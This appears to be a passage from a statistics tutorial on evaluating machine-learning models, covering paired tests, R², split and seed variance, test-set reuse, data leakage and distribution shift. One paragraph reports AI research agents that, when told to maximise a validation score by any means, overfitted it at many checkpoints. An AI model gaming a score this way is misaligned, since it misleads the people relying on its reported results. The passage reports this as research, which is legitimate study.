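A is wrong on 6.25% of the records and B on 5.25%, so B is ahead by 1.0 percentage point. To find the standard error of that lead, give each record the value 1 if only A is wrong, −1 if only B is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The lead is the average of these values. With *b* = 70 records on which only A is wrong and *c* = 50 on which only B is, its standard error is

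$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0600 - 0.0001}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.0055$$

or 0.55 points. If the analysts had tested each model on its own 2,000 records, the variances of the two scores would add up, and the standard error would be √((0.0586 + 0.0497)/2,000), or 0.74 points. They would need about 3,600 records for each model to get back to 0.55.

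The paired figure is smaller because the models tend to fail on the same patients. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 7 of the 2,000 records, but both are wrong on 55.

McNemar's test uses the same counts to calculate a p-value. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, explain the reasoning. If the two models are equally accurate, each record on which only one of them is wrong is equally likely to favour either. The 70 is then like the number of heads in 120 tosses of a fair coin, and

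$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{120}} \approx 1.8$$

The p-value is about 0.07, or 0.08 by an exact binomial calculation. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.1 to 2.1 points. This is weak evidence that B is better, and it doesn't show that the two are equal. If the hospital has to choose today and the models cost the same to run, B is the better choice.

The 1,880 records on which the models agree don't affect *z*, so the test needs more than each model's total errors. If A alone had been wrong on 25 records and B alone on 5, with both wrong on 100, the totals would still be 125 and 105, but *z* would be 3.7. Research papers usually print only the totals, and Gorman and Bedrick note that readers can rarely run the test from published results. Publishing each model's predictions for every test record would let readers run it.

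Recall again depends only on the 100 readmissions. Suppose A misses 30 of them and B misses 24, with 20 missed by both. B's recall is 6 points higher, but the models disagree on only 14 readmissions. B alone catches 10 of these and A alone catches 4, which gives an exact p-value of 0.18.

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as models are added. Six models make 15 pairs, and at a threshold of 0.05 some may look different by luck. To correct for this, the Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) applies it to exact McNemar tests of language models on 1,664 questions about patients. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*,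 fits one statistical model to the scores of all the language models at once. With six language models and 1,497 shared questions, claims that one was better than another held up only when the analysis both paired the questions and corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Scores from test sets with different spread

Sharing test records matters even more for scores that depend on how widely the outcomes vary. Suppose the hospital also predicts how many days patients will stay, and scores the model with R²:

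$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the model's squared errors. The denominator is the sum of the squared errors from predicting the test set's average stay, *ȳ*, for every patient. Hydrologists use the same formula to score predictions of river flow and call it the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency.

Suppose the model is typically off by one day for surgical and medical patients alike:

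| Test patients | Mean stay (days) | Variance of stays | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Medical | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 6 | 13 | 1 | 0.92 |

The model is no more accurate for the combined group than for either part. R² is higher because it compares the model's errors with those from guessing the mean, and guessing six days for everyone is much less accurate than guessing three for surgical patients or nine for medical ones.

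Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *The divide and measure nonconformity*, give an example with river flow, where a model scored 0.77 on one period, 0.75 on a flood that followed, and 0.80 on the two together. They proved that the overall score can be higher than the score on every part but never lower than the lowest. In one dry river basin, the model scored above 0.7 over the whole test period but below zero in four individual years. Klotz and colleagues attribute this largely to the score's formula, because in some years the flow varied so little that the year's average was a very hard prediction to beat.

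An R² of 0.92 at one hospital and 0.75 at another can therefore describe equally accurate models. On a single test set, R² ranks models exactly as the mean squared error does, because the denominator is the same for every model. Klotz and colleagues consider differences in the denominator a small concern for random splits of one dataset, whose parts have similar spread. For other comparisons, analysts can report the mean squared error or divide it by one fixed variance, such as that of the training set. Even then, errors may differ between groups of patients because one group is harder to predict.

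Precision has a similar weakness because it depends on the readmission rate. A model with 70% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate has a precision of 42% when 5% of patients are readmitted and 61% when 10% are.

### What one split hides

McNemar's test compares two finished models. A different split would have given the analysts different training records and therefore different models. A different seed, the number that determines random choices in training such as a neural network's starting weights, might also have changed the models. Both kinds of variation matter if the analysts want to claim that B's method is better than A's, because this particular B could have beaten this particular A by chance.

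Gorman and Bedrick drew attention to the problem by studying taggers, programs that label each word in a text as a noun, verb and so on. Researchers had long compared taggers on one standard split of the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Gorman and Bedrick retrained six taggers on that split and found that every difference in accuracy between them was statistically significant. They then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits of similar size. The Stanford tagger had labelled 97.35% of words correctly on the standard split and another tagger, LAPOS, had labelled 97.22%, but Stanford's lead was significant on only one of the random splits.

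That count makes the standard result look less reliable than it was. Gorman and Bedrick used a stricter threshold for the random splits because they were running 20 tests, and the Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS on only two of the 20 splits. The other four comparisons between neighbouring taggers held on at least 19. More worryingly, the Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS on 14 of 20 random splits of a re-annotated version of much of the same text. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that its lead came from overfitting to the standard split. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) replied that random splits overestimate how well systems do on new text. This is a fair warning about the scores, but a split can inflate both systems' scores and still rank them correctly.

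In more recent measurements, whether the split or the seed matters more varies between papers. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), changing only the randomness in training moved a model's score by 1.5 points, while changing the held-out problems moved it by 11.0. Each type of problem had only five to ten examples, so holding out 20% meant testing on one or two of each. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the test had 1,000 items, which gave a sampling error of ±3.4 points. Retraining the same language model on the same data with new seeds produced about twice as much variation. The choice of test records probably matters more when there are few of them, but the seed can matter more when there are many and training is unstable.

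The training seed can also change which model scores best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares variants of a tool for interpreting how language models work internally. On nine of its measures, a different variant scored best under each of three training seeds.

Rerunning a finished model with a new seed is a much weaker check than retraining it. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports that the standard deviation across three such runs of one model was below 0.5 points on every task measured. It adds that this spread cannot be used to judge whether two models differ, because every run used the same test items.

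### Repeated splits and corrected tests

Researchers who train neural networks often retrain on one split with several seeds and average the scores. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) shows that this reduces the error that comes from the particular training run, but not the error that comes from which records are in the test set. Drawing a new split for each run reduces both.

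The benefit of averaging scores over several random splits can be measured by how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally steady score. With 200 splits of simulated data, the factor was about 5 for ridge regression, a stable linear method, and 15 for a method that draws new random features at each fit. With 20 splits of medical images and restaurant reviews, it was up to about 11.

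Averaging over repeated splits can also change which model ranks first. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of reviews. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on most single splits, but it occasionally failed to learn at all, and its average score was slightly lower. BERT ranked first in 24% of comparisons using a single split and 56% of those using an average over 20 splits. Someone who will train a model once and can discard a failed run may still reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

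An ordinary t-test can overstate the significance of an average difference across random splits. Suppose the analysts compare methods A and B on 10 random 80/20 splits. B leads by 0.9 points on average, and the leads have a standard deviation of 0.6. The t-test would use a standard error of 0.6/√10, or 0.19 points, which is too small because the splits share records.

Let σ² be the variance of the lead on one split and τ the covariance between the leads on two splits. The average over *K* splits then has variance

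$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

The second term doesn't shrink as *K* grows. Eve and colleagues cite an approximation that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003, in which τ is σ² times the share held out for testing, here 20%. The spread between splits is also misleading, because results that share records resemble each other. The expected value of the observed variance *s*² is σ² − τ, or 80% of σ². Putting these together gives

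$$\text{Var(average lead)} \approx s^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

The ordinary test leaves out the second fraction. Including it raises the standard error to 0.6 × √(0.1 + 0.25), or 0.35 points, and lowers the t-value from 4.7 to 2.5. The correction matters more as the number of splits grows. With 100 splits, the ordinary standard error would be 0.06 points and the corrected one 0.31, so the ordinary test would make even small differences look significant.

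The correction is only approximate. Nadeau and Bengio proved that none of the usual kinds of estimator is unbiased for this variance in general. Their approximation implies that using 20 splits is equivalent to having about 4.2 times as much test data. This is close to the 4.1 that Eve and colleagues found for ridge regression but well below the figures for less stable methods, so the corrected test is probably too cautious for those methods. Eve and colleagues also found that the average over one set of splits ranks the methods correctly much more often than a significance test on the same splits detects a real difference.

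Splitting one dataset repeatedly cannot show how two models would compare on other data. Szymański and Gorman (2020) therefore cross-validate on several datasets and estimate the probability that one model will beat the other, or that they will be practically equivalent.

### Using one test set many times

The margins of error so far assume that the analysts chose their models without looking at the test scores. Suppose they want a 95% guarantee that covers several models at once. The chance that at least one of *M* scores is off by ε or more is at most *M* times the chance for a single score, so Hoeffding's bound becomes

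$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 2,000 test records, the margin widens from 3.0 points for one model to 4.1 points for 20 models fixed in advance. For a million such models, it would be only 6.6 points.

If the analysts look at each score before deciding what to try next, setting *M* to 20 is no longer valid. Each new model then depends on the test records through the earlier scores, and *M* has to count every model the analysts might have tried if the scores had come out differently. The formula still works if that number is finite:

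| How the analysts choose the 20 models | Models they might have tried | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | 20 | 4.1 |
| One at a time, learning only whether each beat the best so far | 524,288 | 6.5 |
| One at a time, seeing the exact number of errors | about 5 × 10⁶² | 19 |

A margin of 19 points is too wide to be useful for a model with a 5% error rate. It is a worst case, but a test score can still be far off. Suppose half the test patients had been readmitted, and someone submits 401 sets of predictions made by tossing a coin. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The person reverses every set that scored below 50% and submits the majority vote of all 401. The vote is right about 64% of the time on the test set, although it can't predict readmission for new patients.

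*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to reuse a test set safely. Analysts have no direct access to the test records. They submit each model to an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the model's error on the training records with its error on the test records. If the two are close, Thresholdout returns the training error, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test error with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more results.

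With a threshold of 2 points, the method would return 4.8% for a model with 4.8% training error and 5.3% test error. A flexible model that fits its training records perfectly would use up some of the budget every time, so the method suits simple models better. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the number of test records. The hospital could more easily do all the choosing on the validation set and take only A and B to the test set.

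### How much overfitting happens in practice

The best evidence on ordinary reuse of a test set comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants can submit predictions repeatedly, but until the deadline they see only their score on a public part of the test set. Their score on a private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the top entries, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets, such as one with 500 records in total, or public and private parts from different distributions. Kaggle's rules may have limited overfitting, since entrants who overfit to the public part risk losing on the private one.

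Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and also found small effects. In each run they tried 30 random settings and picked the best, either by validation score or by test score. Picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small set of sentence pairs. At most one pair of neighbouring models swapped ranks on any benchmark.

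Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers may tune on the test set if they report it openly. That is reasonable for ranking models if everyone does it, but unfair if only one side does. If the hospital's analysts had tuned B on the test set and A on the validation set, the resulting advantage of 1.0 to 1.6 points could explain B's whole lead. The experiment covered only one search with random settings, and people who study each result before their next attempt could overfit more.

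AI agents that do machine-learning research work in this way, and can try hundreds of models. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude improve models for eight tasks, using scores from a validation set. These scores stayed close to the scores on records the agents never used. The agents did about as well when told only whether each model beat the best so far, so they apparently made little use of the fine detail in exact scores that makes overfitting possible. The researchers then gave the agents the validation records and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused records.

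Leaderboards for language models may be more vulnerable because many publish separate scores for several tasks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four such benchmarks with a version of the coin-toss trick. They built thousands of systems that randomly chose which of two language models would answer each question, then combined the ones that had done well. When they saw an overall score only if it set a new record, the final system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. The figure was 95.2% when they saw a system's task scores whenever no earlier system had matched or beaten it on every task. These were deliberate attacks with at least 2,048 submissions each, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

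All of these results hold only if the test answers are hidden. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), versions of two older language models, BART and T5, were trained on the test questions of a benchmark with public answers. They reached strong leaderboard scores without any meaningful ability to generalise.

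## Keeping related records on the same side of the split

The researchers copied test answers into the training data for BART and T5, but an ordinary random split can have a similar effect if the data pool contains related records. A hospital may have stored one admission twice, or admitted one patient five times. In other fields, the related records may be forest plots a kilometre apart or molecules that differ by a few atoms. If one record is in the training set and a closely related one is in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the similarity, which won't help it with a new patient or an unfamiliar forest.

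### A model that recognises patients

Suppose the hospital's 10,000 admissions came from 2,000 patients with five admissions each. The hospital counts a readmission only if the patient returns within 30 days, so most repeat visits don't count. 400 of the patients have a 25% risk of readmission after every stay, and the other 1,600 have none. That gives the usual 500 readmissions. Nothing in the records explains why those 400 patients are at risk, but their dates of birth and postcodes identify them.

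A flexible model could learn to predict a readmission whenever one of the same patient's training admissions led to one. The analysts split the admissions 80/20 at random. For a test admission that did lead to a readmission, each of the patient's other four admissions has an 80% chance of being in the training set and a 25% chance of having led to a readmission. The model therefore catches the case with probability

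$$1 - (1 - 0.8 \times 0.25)^4 = 1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$$

The model flags 59% of the same patients' other 1,500 admissions, equal to its recall, so its false-alarm rate is 0.59 × 1,500/9,500, or 9.3%. The AUC of a model that outputs only yes or no is (1 + recall − false-alarm rate)/2, which gives 0.75 here, about the same as the logistic regression for pain after surgery.

If the analysts instead put 400 whole patients in the test set, none of those patients has an earlier admission in the training data, and the model flags nobody. Its recall is 0 and its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. With either split, the training and test sets can match closely on age, outcome and every other variable, so a table of marginal distributions wouldn't reveal the problem.

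### Why a closer match can make the leakage worse

Some matching methods deliberately send similar records to opposite sets. Data twinning, for example, puts one of every five neighbours in the test set and the other four in the training set. A patient's five admissions share an age, an address and probably several long-term illnesses, so they may well be each other's nearest neighbours. If twinning groups them that way, every test admission has all four of its relatives in the training set:

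| Split | Recall | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, by admission | 59% | 9.3% | 0.75 |
| Twinning, one admission per patient in the test set | 68% | 10.8% | 0.79 |
| Whole patients | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

Twinning gives the closest match and also the most misleading score. The similarity-based folds of Farias and colleagues carry the same risk, because they spread ten similar records over ten folds. Kennard-Stone doesn't prevent this either, because after picking an admission for training, it picks near-copies of that admission last, so they tend to end up in the test set.

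Joseph and Vakayil exclude time series from SPlit because the observations are not independent. They also adapt the algorithm for cases where a validation set is taken from the training set, keeping validation records away from test records because closeness between the two could bias the test. The same concern applies when a training record and a test record are close because they describe the same patient.

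### The EEG Eye State recording

One of the datasets in Tan and Grellois's comparison of splitting methods has this problem. The task is to predict whether a person's eyes are open or closed from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity taken from the scalp. A random split gave an F1 of 0.965 and Kennard-Stone gave 0.701. Tan and Grellois connect this difference with Kennard-Stone's poor match between the training and test distributions. Their own swapping method raised the MMD similarity score to 100%, from 18.6% with the stratified split, but the F1 was 0.964 with both.

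The high scores may instead come from splitting neighbouring rows between the training and test sets. The dataset's page, *EEG Eye State* (Roesler, 2013), describes one continuous 117-second recording with 14,980 rows in time order, or 128 rows per second. After a random 70/30 split, 91% of the test rows have a training row immediately before or after them, less than a hundredth of a second away. Eyes rarely open or close that fast, so a model can nearly always get the right label by copying it from a neighbouring row.

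A tutorial, Machine Learning Mastery's *A Case Study in How to Avoid Methodological Errors*, tested this with a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the three most similar training rows and predicts their majority answer:

| Training rows | Test rows | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random 90% | Other 10% | 97.0 |
| First 90% | Last 10% | 52.7 |
| Last 90% | First 10% | 52.9 |
| All rows before the one being predicted | Last 10% | 95.3 |
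| Only the ten rows before it | Last 10% | 99.2 |

The person's eyes were open in about 55% of the rows, so accuracy on the unshuffled blocks was close to what guessing would give. Accuracy was highest when the model had only the ten preceding rows, because it could then repeat the latest eye state, which it wouldn't have in real use. Friedrich's student poster, *Pattern Mining on EEG data*, reports a similar drop for a nearest-neighbour model, from 97% with shuffled rows to 50% with unshuffled ones.

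These are small, informal tests. Each block lasts about 12 seconds and may contain only a few changes of eye state, so the 53% is much less precise than you would expect from about 1,400 rows. Other models may do better. Friedrich's boosted decision trees averaged 74% over five parts of the data, although accuracy on the last part was much lower. Still, the 0.965 clearly doesn't estimate how well a model would do on a new recording. The dataset also contains only one person, so nobody can use it to measure performance on new people.

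The 0.701 isn't a reliable estimate either. For large datasets, Tan and Grellois used a fast version of Kennard-Stone that works with at most 500 records, and they made only one split. The low score could be due to an unusual training set just as easily as to reduced leakage.

Leakage between neighbouring samples is a general risk with EEG data. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that samples recorded close together share slow drifts in the signal, changes in electrode contact and the person's background brain state, and recommends splitting along the boundaries of sessions, blocks or people. Leakage sometimes has only a small effect, however. In *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), which covers a technique that measures brain activity with near-infrared light, keeping consecutive trials together lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average, and by only 0.3 when two of the tasks were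 left out. Each record there is a whole trial rather than a 128th of a second, which probably explains much of the difference. Splitting by block can leave the test sets unbalanced.

### Duplicates and repeated measurements of the same people

Leakage is common in published work. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in hundreds of papers across 17 fields. That count includes other kinds of leakage, such as preparing the data before splitting it.

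Standard benchmarks have this problem too. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare models on tabular data, and found leaks in 11. One of them, Gesture Phase, has 9,873 rows from seven videos of three people, and researchers usually split the rows at random. Another contains snapshots of the same Facebook posts taken at different times. A model that looks up similar training rows benefited from this leak and appeared far better than its competitors.

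Researchers can measure the inflation by testing the same kind of model with both kinds of split. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) did this with two sets of voice recordings. The first had six or seven recordings from each of 32 people, and the task was to tell the 24 with Parkinson's disease from the 8 without it. The second had about 140 recordings from each of 42 patients, and the task was to predict how severe their disease was. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) made a similar comparison with images for detecting leukaemia.

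| Task | Measure | Split by record | Split by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease from voice | AUC | 0.892 | 0.693 |
| Severity of Parkinson's from voice | R² | 0.105 | −0.037 |
| Leukaemia from images | AUC | 0.920 | 0.880 |

The size of the first drop is uncertain because there were only 32 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.087 to 0.330, but even the lower end is a large drop. The voice recordings do contain some information about who has the disease, since 0.693 is better than chance.

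On the severity task, the model did slightly worse on new patients than a baseline that predicts the average for everyone. It relied mainly on age, which differs between patients but barely changes within one patient's recordings. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the record-level model had largely learned who each patient was. They also tested a random forest on new patients, and its R² was −0.483, so the simplicity of the original model doesn't explain its failure.

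The drop for the leukaemia images was much smaller. Both models in that comparison used fixed features, which they couldn't adapt to individual patients. The researchers suspect that neural networks trained directly on the images would show a larger drop, but they didn't test this.

The effect of exact duplicates also varies between datasets. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), putting copies of records on both sides of the split raised the AUC by as much as 0.048 on one dataset. The rise was smaller on others, partly because some models already had an AUC near 1.

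*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) studied models that categorise purchases from their text descriptions. Keeping identical descriptions on the same side of the split lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points for models that learned from the words. On a random split of one dataset, the language model DistilBERT scored 43.8% overall, 54.0% on descriptions that also appeared in training and 29.6% on new ones. By these figures, about 58% of the test rows had an identical description in the training set.

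When identical descriptions were kept together, every test description was new to the model, and it scored 40.4%, compared with 29.6% on the new descriptions in a random split. After a random split, the descriptions missing from training are mostly rare ones, which may be harder to classify. Splitting by description puts common ones in the test set as well. Analysts therefore can't always correct a leaky score by removing test records that have duplicates in the training set, because the remaining records may not be typical.

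### Neighbouring places

Nearby places tend to be alike, which geographers call spatial autocorrelation. Vervoort, Kapoor and colleagues write in *Confronting data leakage in environmental model optimisation* that environmental data are especially prone to leakage because researchers sample nature sparsely and many environmental variables, such as rainfall and soil moisture, are correlated.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured the effect on maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare. They combined measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into about 60,000 squares one kilometre across. A random forest predicted each square's biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain.

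In ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, the model had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. Ploton and colleagues then divided the squares into 44 geographical clusters and left out one cluster at a time. The R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes, not much better than the 82 tonnes from predicting the average everywhere.

They also tested 1,000 squares one at a time, removing the training squares within a chosen distance of each. With no squares removed, the R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to almost zero beyond 100 km. Biomass was correlated over distances up to about 120 km.

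A model that used only each square's coordinates did about as well as the original at every distance. The satellite and environmental data were also distinctive enough to predict a square's location to within about 25 km. The original model had probably been using them to infer a square's location, then predicting the biomass of nearby training squares. A standard check for leftover spatial patterns in the model's errors showed no problem, because the model had already fitted those patterns.

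Leaving out whole regions can also make a model look worse than it will be in use. If surveyors had chosen the 60,000 squares at random from the entire map, a random split would estimate the map's average error fairly well, because the unsurveyed squares would be about as close to a training square as the test squares are. Autocorrelation would help the model as much in use as in the test.

The surveyed squares in central Africa are in dense clusters with large gaps between them, so this argument doesn't rescue the 0.53. But the right figure depends on how much of the map is far from any survey. As a rough calculation, suppose the error is 56.5 tonnes for squares near a surveyed one and 82 tonnes for all the others. If 80% of the map is near a survey, the overall error is

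$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 56.5^2 + 0.2 \times 82^2} \approx 62 \text{ tonnes}$$

The 77.5 tonnes from leaving out whole clusters would then be much too pessimistic. It would be about right if only 20% of the map were near a survey.

*Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models that work with tables, makes the same point with two people who need different splits of one set of bank transactions. One wants to find fraud among past transactions and can split them at random, even though they are related, because the cases to be checked come from the same historical records. The other wants to stop fraud in new transactions and has to test on later ones. A split that is stricter than the task requires can underestimate a model's performance.

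### Similar molecules and proteins

Chemical datasets often contain families of nearly identical molecules, because chemists tend to make many variants of a promising one. The variants have different names and no shared identification number, so analysts have to decide how similar two molecules must be to count as related.

*Refnd* (2026) presents a method for keeping related records on the same side of a split and applies it to peptides, which are short chains of the same building blocks as proteins. With random splits, the correlation between predicted and measured potency in killing microbes was 0.599 for a linear model and 0.664 for a small neural network. When similar sequences had to stay on the same side, it fell to about 0.51 for both, averaged over ten splits. The neural network's lead shrank from 0.065 to 0.022, so much of its advantage probably came from similarities between training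 and test peptides.

Grouping similar molecules is harder than grouping a patient's admissions. MMseqs2, a standard program for clustering sequences, separated the peptides better than a random split did, but some pairs on opposite sides were still more similar than the chosen limit. Also, if molecule A resembles B and B resembles C, all three have to go in one group, even if A and C have little in common. If the similarity limit is too low, one group can contain most of the dataset.

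The right limit again depends on the intended use. A laboratory looking for new families of peptides needs the strict test, but one making small changes to peptides it has already measured could reasonably expect accuracy closer to the random-split figure.

### Splitting by group

For the hospital, a split that keeps related records together has these steps:

1. Decide what will be new when the model is in use. If it will be used on patients the hospital has never treated, the group is the patient. If it will also be used at other hospitals, the group is the hospital.
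2. Give every record a group label. Merge groups that turn out to be the same, such as one patient registered under two numbers. Do this before removing or altering any records.
3. Sort the patients into bands by how many readmissions each had. Shuffle each band and move 20% of its patients to the test set, with all their admissions.
4. Check that no patient is in both sets. Then find each test record's closest match in the training set and inspect the closest pairs by eye.
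5. Split the remaining patients in the same way to make the validation set or the folds for cross-validation.

If the groups differ a lot in size, it is better to place the largest first, assigning each to the set that most needs its records. This resembles iterative stratification, but with whole patients instead of single records. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) says that altered copies, such as rotated versions of an image, belong in the same group as the original, and that near-perfect matches across the split are a warning sign.

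Another easy check is to compare how several kinds of model score on a record-level split and a grouped split. In the study of purchases, a model that always predicted the most common category scored about the same on both, as expected, because it ignores the text. If only the models that can memorise records score much lower on the grouped split, leakage is the likely cause. If even the simplest model scores much lower, the grouped test set probably has a different mix of outcomes.

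Analysts who repeat a grouped split may also get identical folds without realising it. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the rows of their voice data ten times before using GroupKFold, a function in the scikit-learn library, and got the same folds every time. The function assigned groups to folds by size, ignoring row order. They switched to StratifiedGroupKFold with shuffling turned on, which gave ten different sets of folds.

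Grouping usually makes the match worse. If the hospital's analysts choose 400 of the 2,000 patients at random, the number of readmissions in the test set has a standard deviation of 11.8, compared with 8.7 when they choose single admissions. Sorting the patients into bands removes most of that variation. With few groups, though, a close match may be impossible. The Parkinson's voice data have only eight people without the disease, so some of the five folds can have only one of them. Accepting an uneven test set is still better than balancing it by dividing a person's recordings between the training and test sets, because analysts can reweight an uneven test set but can't easily correct for leakage.

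The margin of error has to allow for the groups as well. If each patient has *m* test records, and the losses on two records of the same patient have a correlation of ρ, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{grouped}} = \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In the example, the memorising model flags no new patients, so its mistakes are exactly the readmissions, and ρ is 0.21. The standard error of its 5% error rate rises from 0.49 to 0.66 percentage points, so the 2,000 test admissions give about as much precision as 1,100 independent ones. When patients have different numbers of records, analysts can bootstrap by resampling whole patients, as Datta and Miranda Soberanis did.

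For a hospital that mostly sees returning patients, the score from a split grouped by patient may underestimate how well the model performs. A patient's readmission last year is a legitimate predictor of the next one, provided the information was available when the prediction was made. The analysts can report separate scores for new and returning patients, testing the latter only with information from earlier admissions.

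### Public data that a language model has already read

Splitting by group works only if analysts know what the model trained on, and with a pretrained language model they usually don't. If someone downloads a public dataset and holds out 20% of it to test the model, its pretraining data may already contain the whole dataset, including the answers, a problem called pretraining contamination. A new random split doesn't fix this, and neither does matching or grouping, because the leak happened before the split.

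Suppose a model was trained on 300 of the 1,000 questions in a public test, along with their answers. If it gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others, it scores 70.5% overall, but analysts can't calculate the two rates without knowing which questions it was trained on. The researchers in the study of purchases could compare results on seen and new descriptions because they had the training set, but few developers publish the full text used for pretraining.

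The experiment with BART and T5 doesn't show how much contamination inflates ordinary scores, because deliberately training a model on the test questions probably has a much stronger effect than including them a few times in a huge collection of text. Xu and colleagues' concern about the CFQ questions is closer to the usual situation, where leakage is possible but hard to measure.

The safest test records are those that were never public, such as the hospital's own admissions, or that were written after the developers collected the pretraining text. A recent date is not enough, since a new exam may reuse old questions. Analysts can search the web for some of the test questions, but the search could easily miss a paraphrase or translation in the pretraining text.

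## What a change of population does to the score

Keeping the test records private prevents a model from being trained on them, but they still come from the hospital's pool. If that pool leaves out some kinds of patients the model will be used on, every split of it leaves them out too, however closely the two sets match.

Suppose the hospital originally had 11,000 admissions, and the analysts dropped 1,000 because the patient had no fixed address. Model A from the section on comparing models has an error rate of 6.25% on patients like those in the pool and 15% on patients with no fixed address. If the hospital used the model for all its patients, the expected error rate would be (10,000 × 6.25% + 1,000 × 15%)/11,000, or 7.05%. No split of the remaining 10,000 records can reveal the extra 0.8 points.

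StatLect's *Domain shift*, a page from an online statistics textbook, describes such a pool as a sample from a conditional distribution, *P*(*x*, *y* | *z* ∈ *U*), where *z* is a background condition that may not have been recorded and *U* is the limited range of values it had during data collection. In the example, *z* is whether the patient has an address. A random test set measures the expected error only under those conditions.

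### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of the pool and that of the population of use. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines three kinds of shift by which factor changes:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example from the admissions data |
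|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | *P*(*x*) | *P*(*y* given *x*) | More emergency patients |
| Label | *P*(*y*) | *P*(*x* given *y*) | Fewer readmissions among otherwise similar patients |
| Concept | *P*(*y* given *x*) | *P*(*x*) | A new service that prevents readmissions |

As an example of covariate shift, suppose we move the model from a hospital where 40% of admissions are emergencies to one where 70% are. The readmission rate is still 8% for emergency patients and 3% for planned patients. The overall rate rises from 5% to 6.5% only because the mix of patients has changed.

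Label shift can come from how someone assembled the pool. Suppose the archive kept every admission that led to a readmission but only about a fifth of the others. Admissions that led to a readmission then make up 5% of the pool but 1% of all admissions. Readmitted patients in the pool still look like readmitted patients in general (64% were emergency admissions), and the same is true of the other patients.

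As an example of concept shift, suppose the hospital starts a home-visit service that prevents four in five readmissions among every kind of patient. The same kinds of patients still arrive, but the readmission rate falls from 8% to 1.6% for emergencies and from 3% to 0.6% for planned admissions.

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. In the label-shift example, the readmission rate among emergencies is also about 1.6% in the real population, so *P*(*y* given *x*) has changed there too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses "concept shift" for cases where both conditional distributions change, and allows *P*(*x*) to change with them. A real move between hospitals probably involves several kinds of shift at once.

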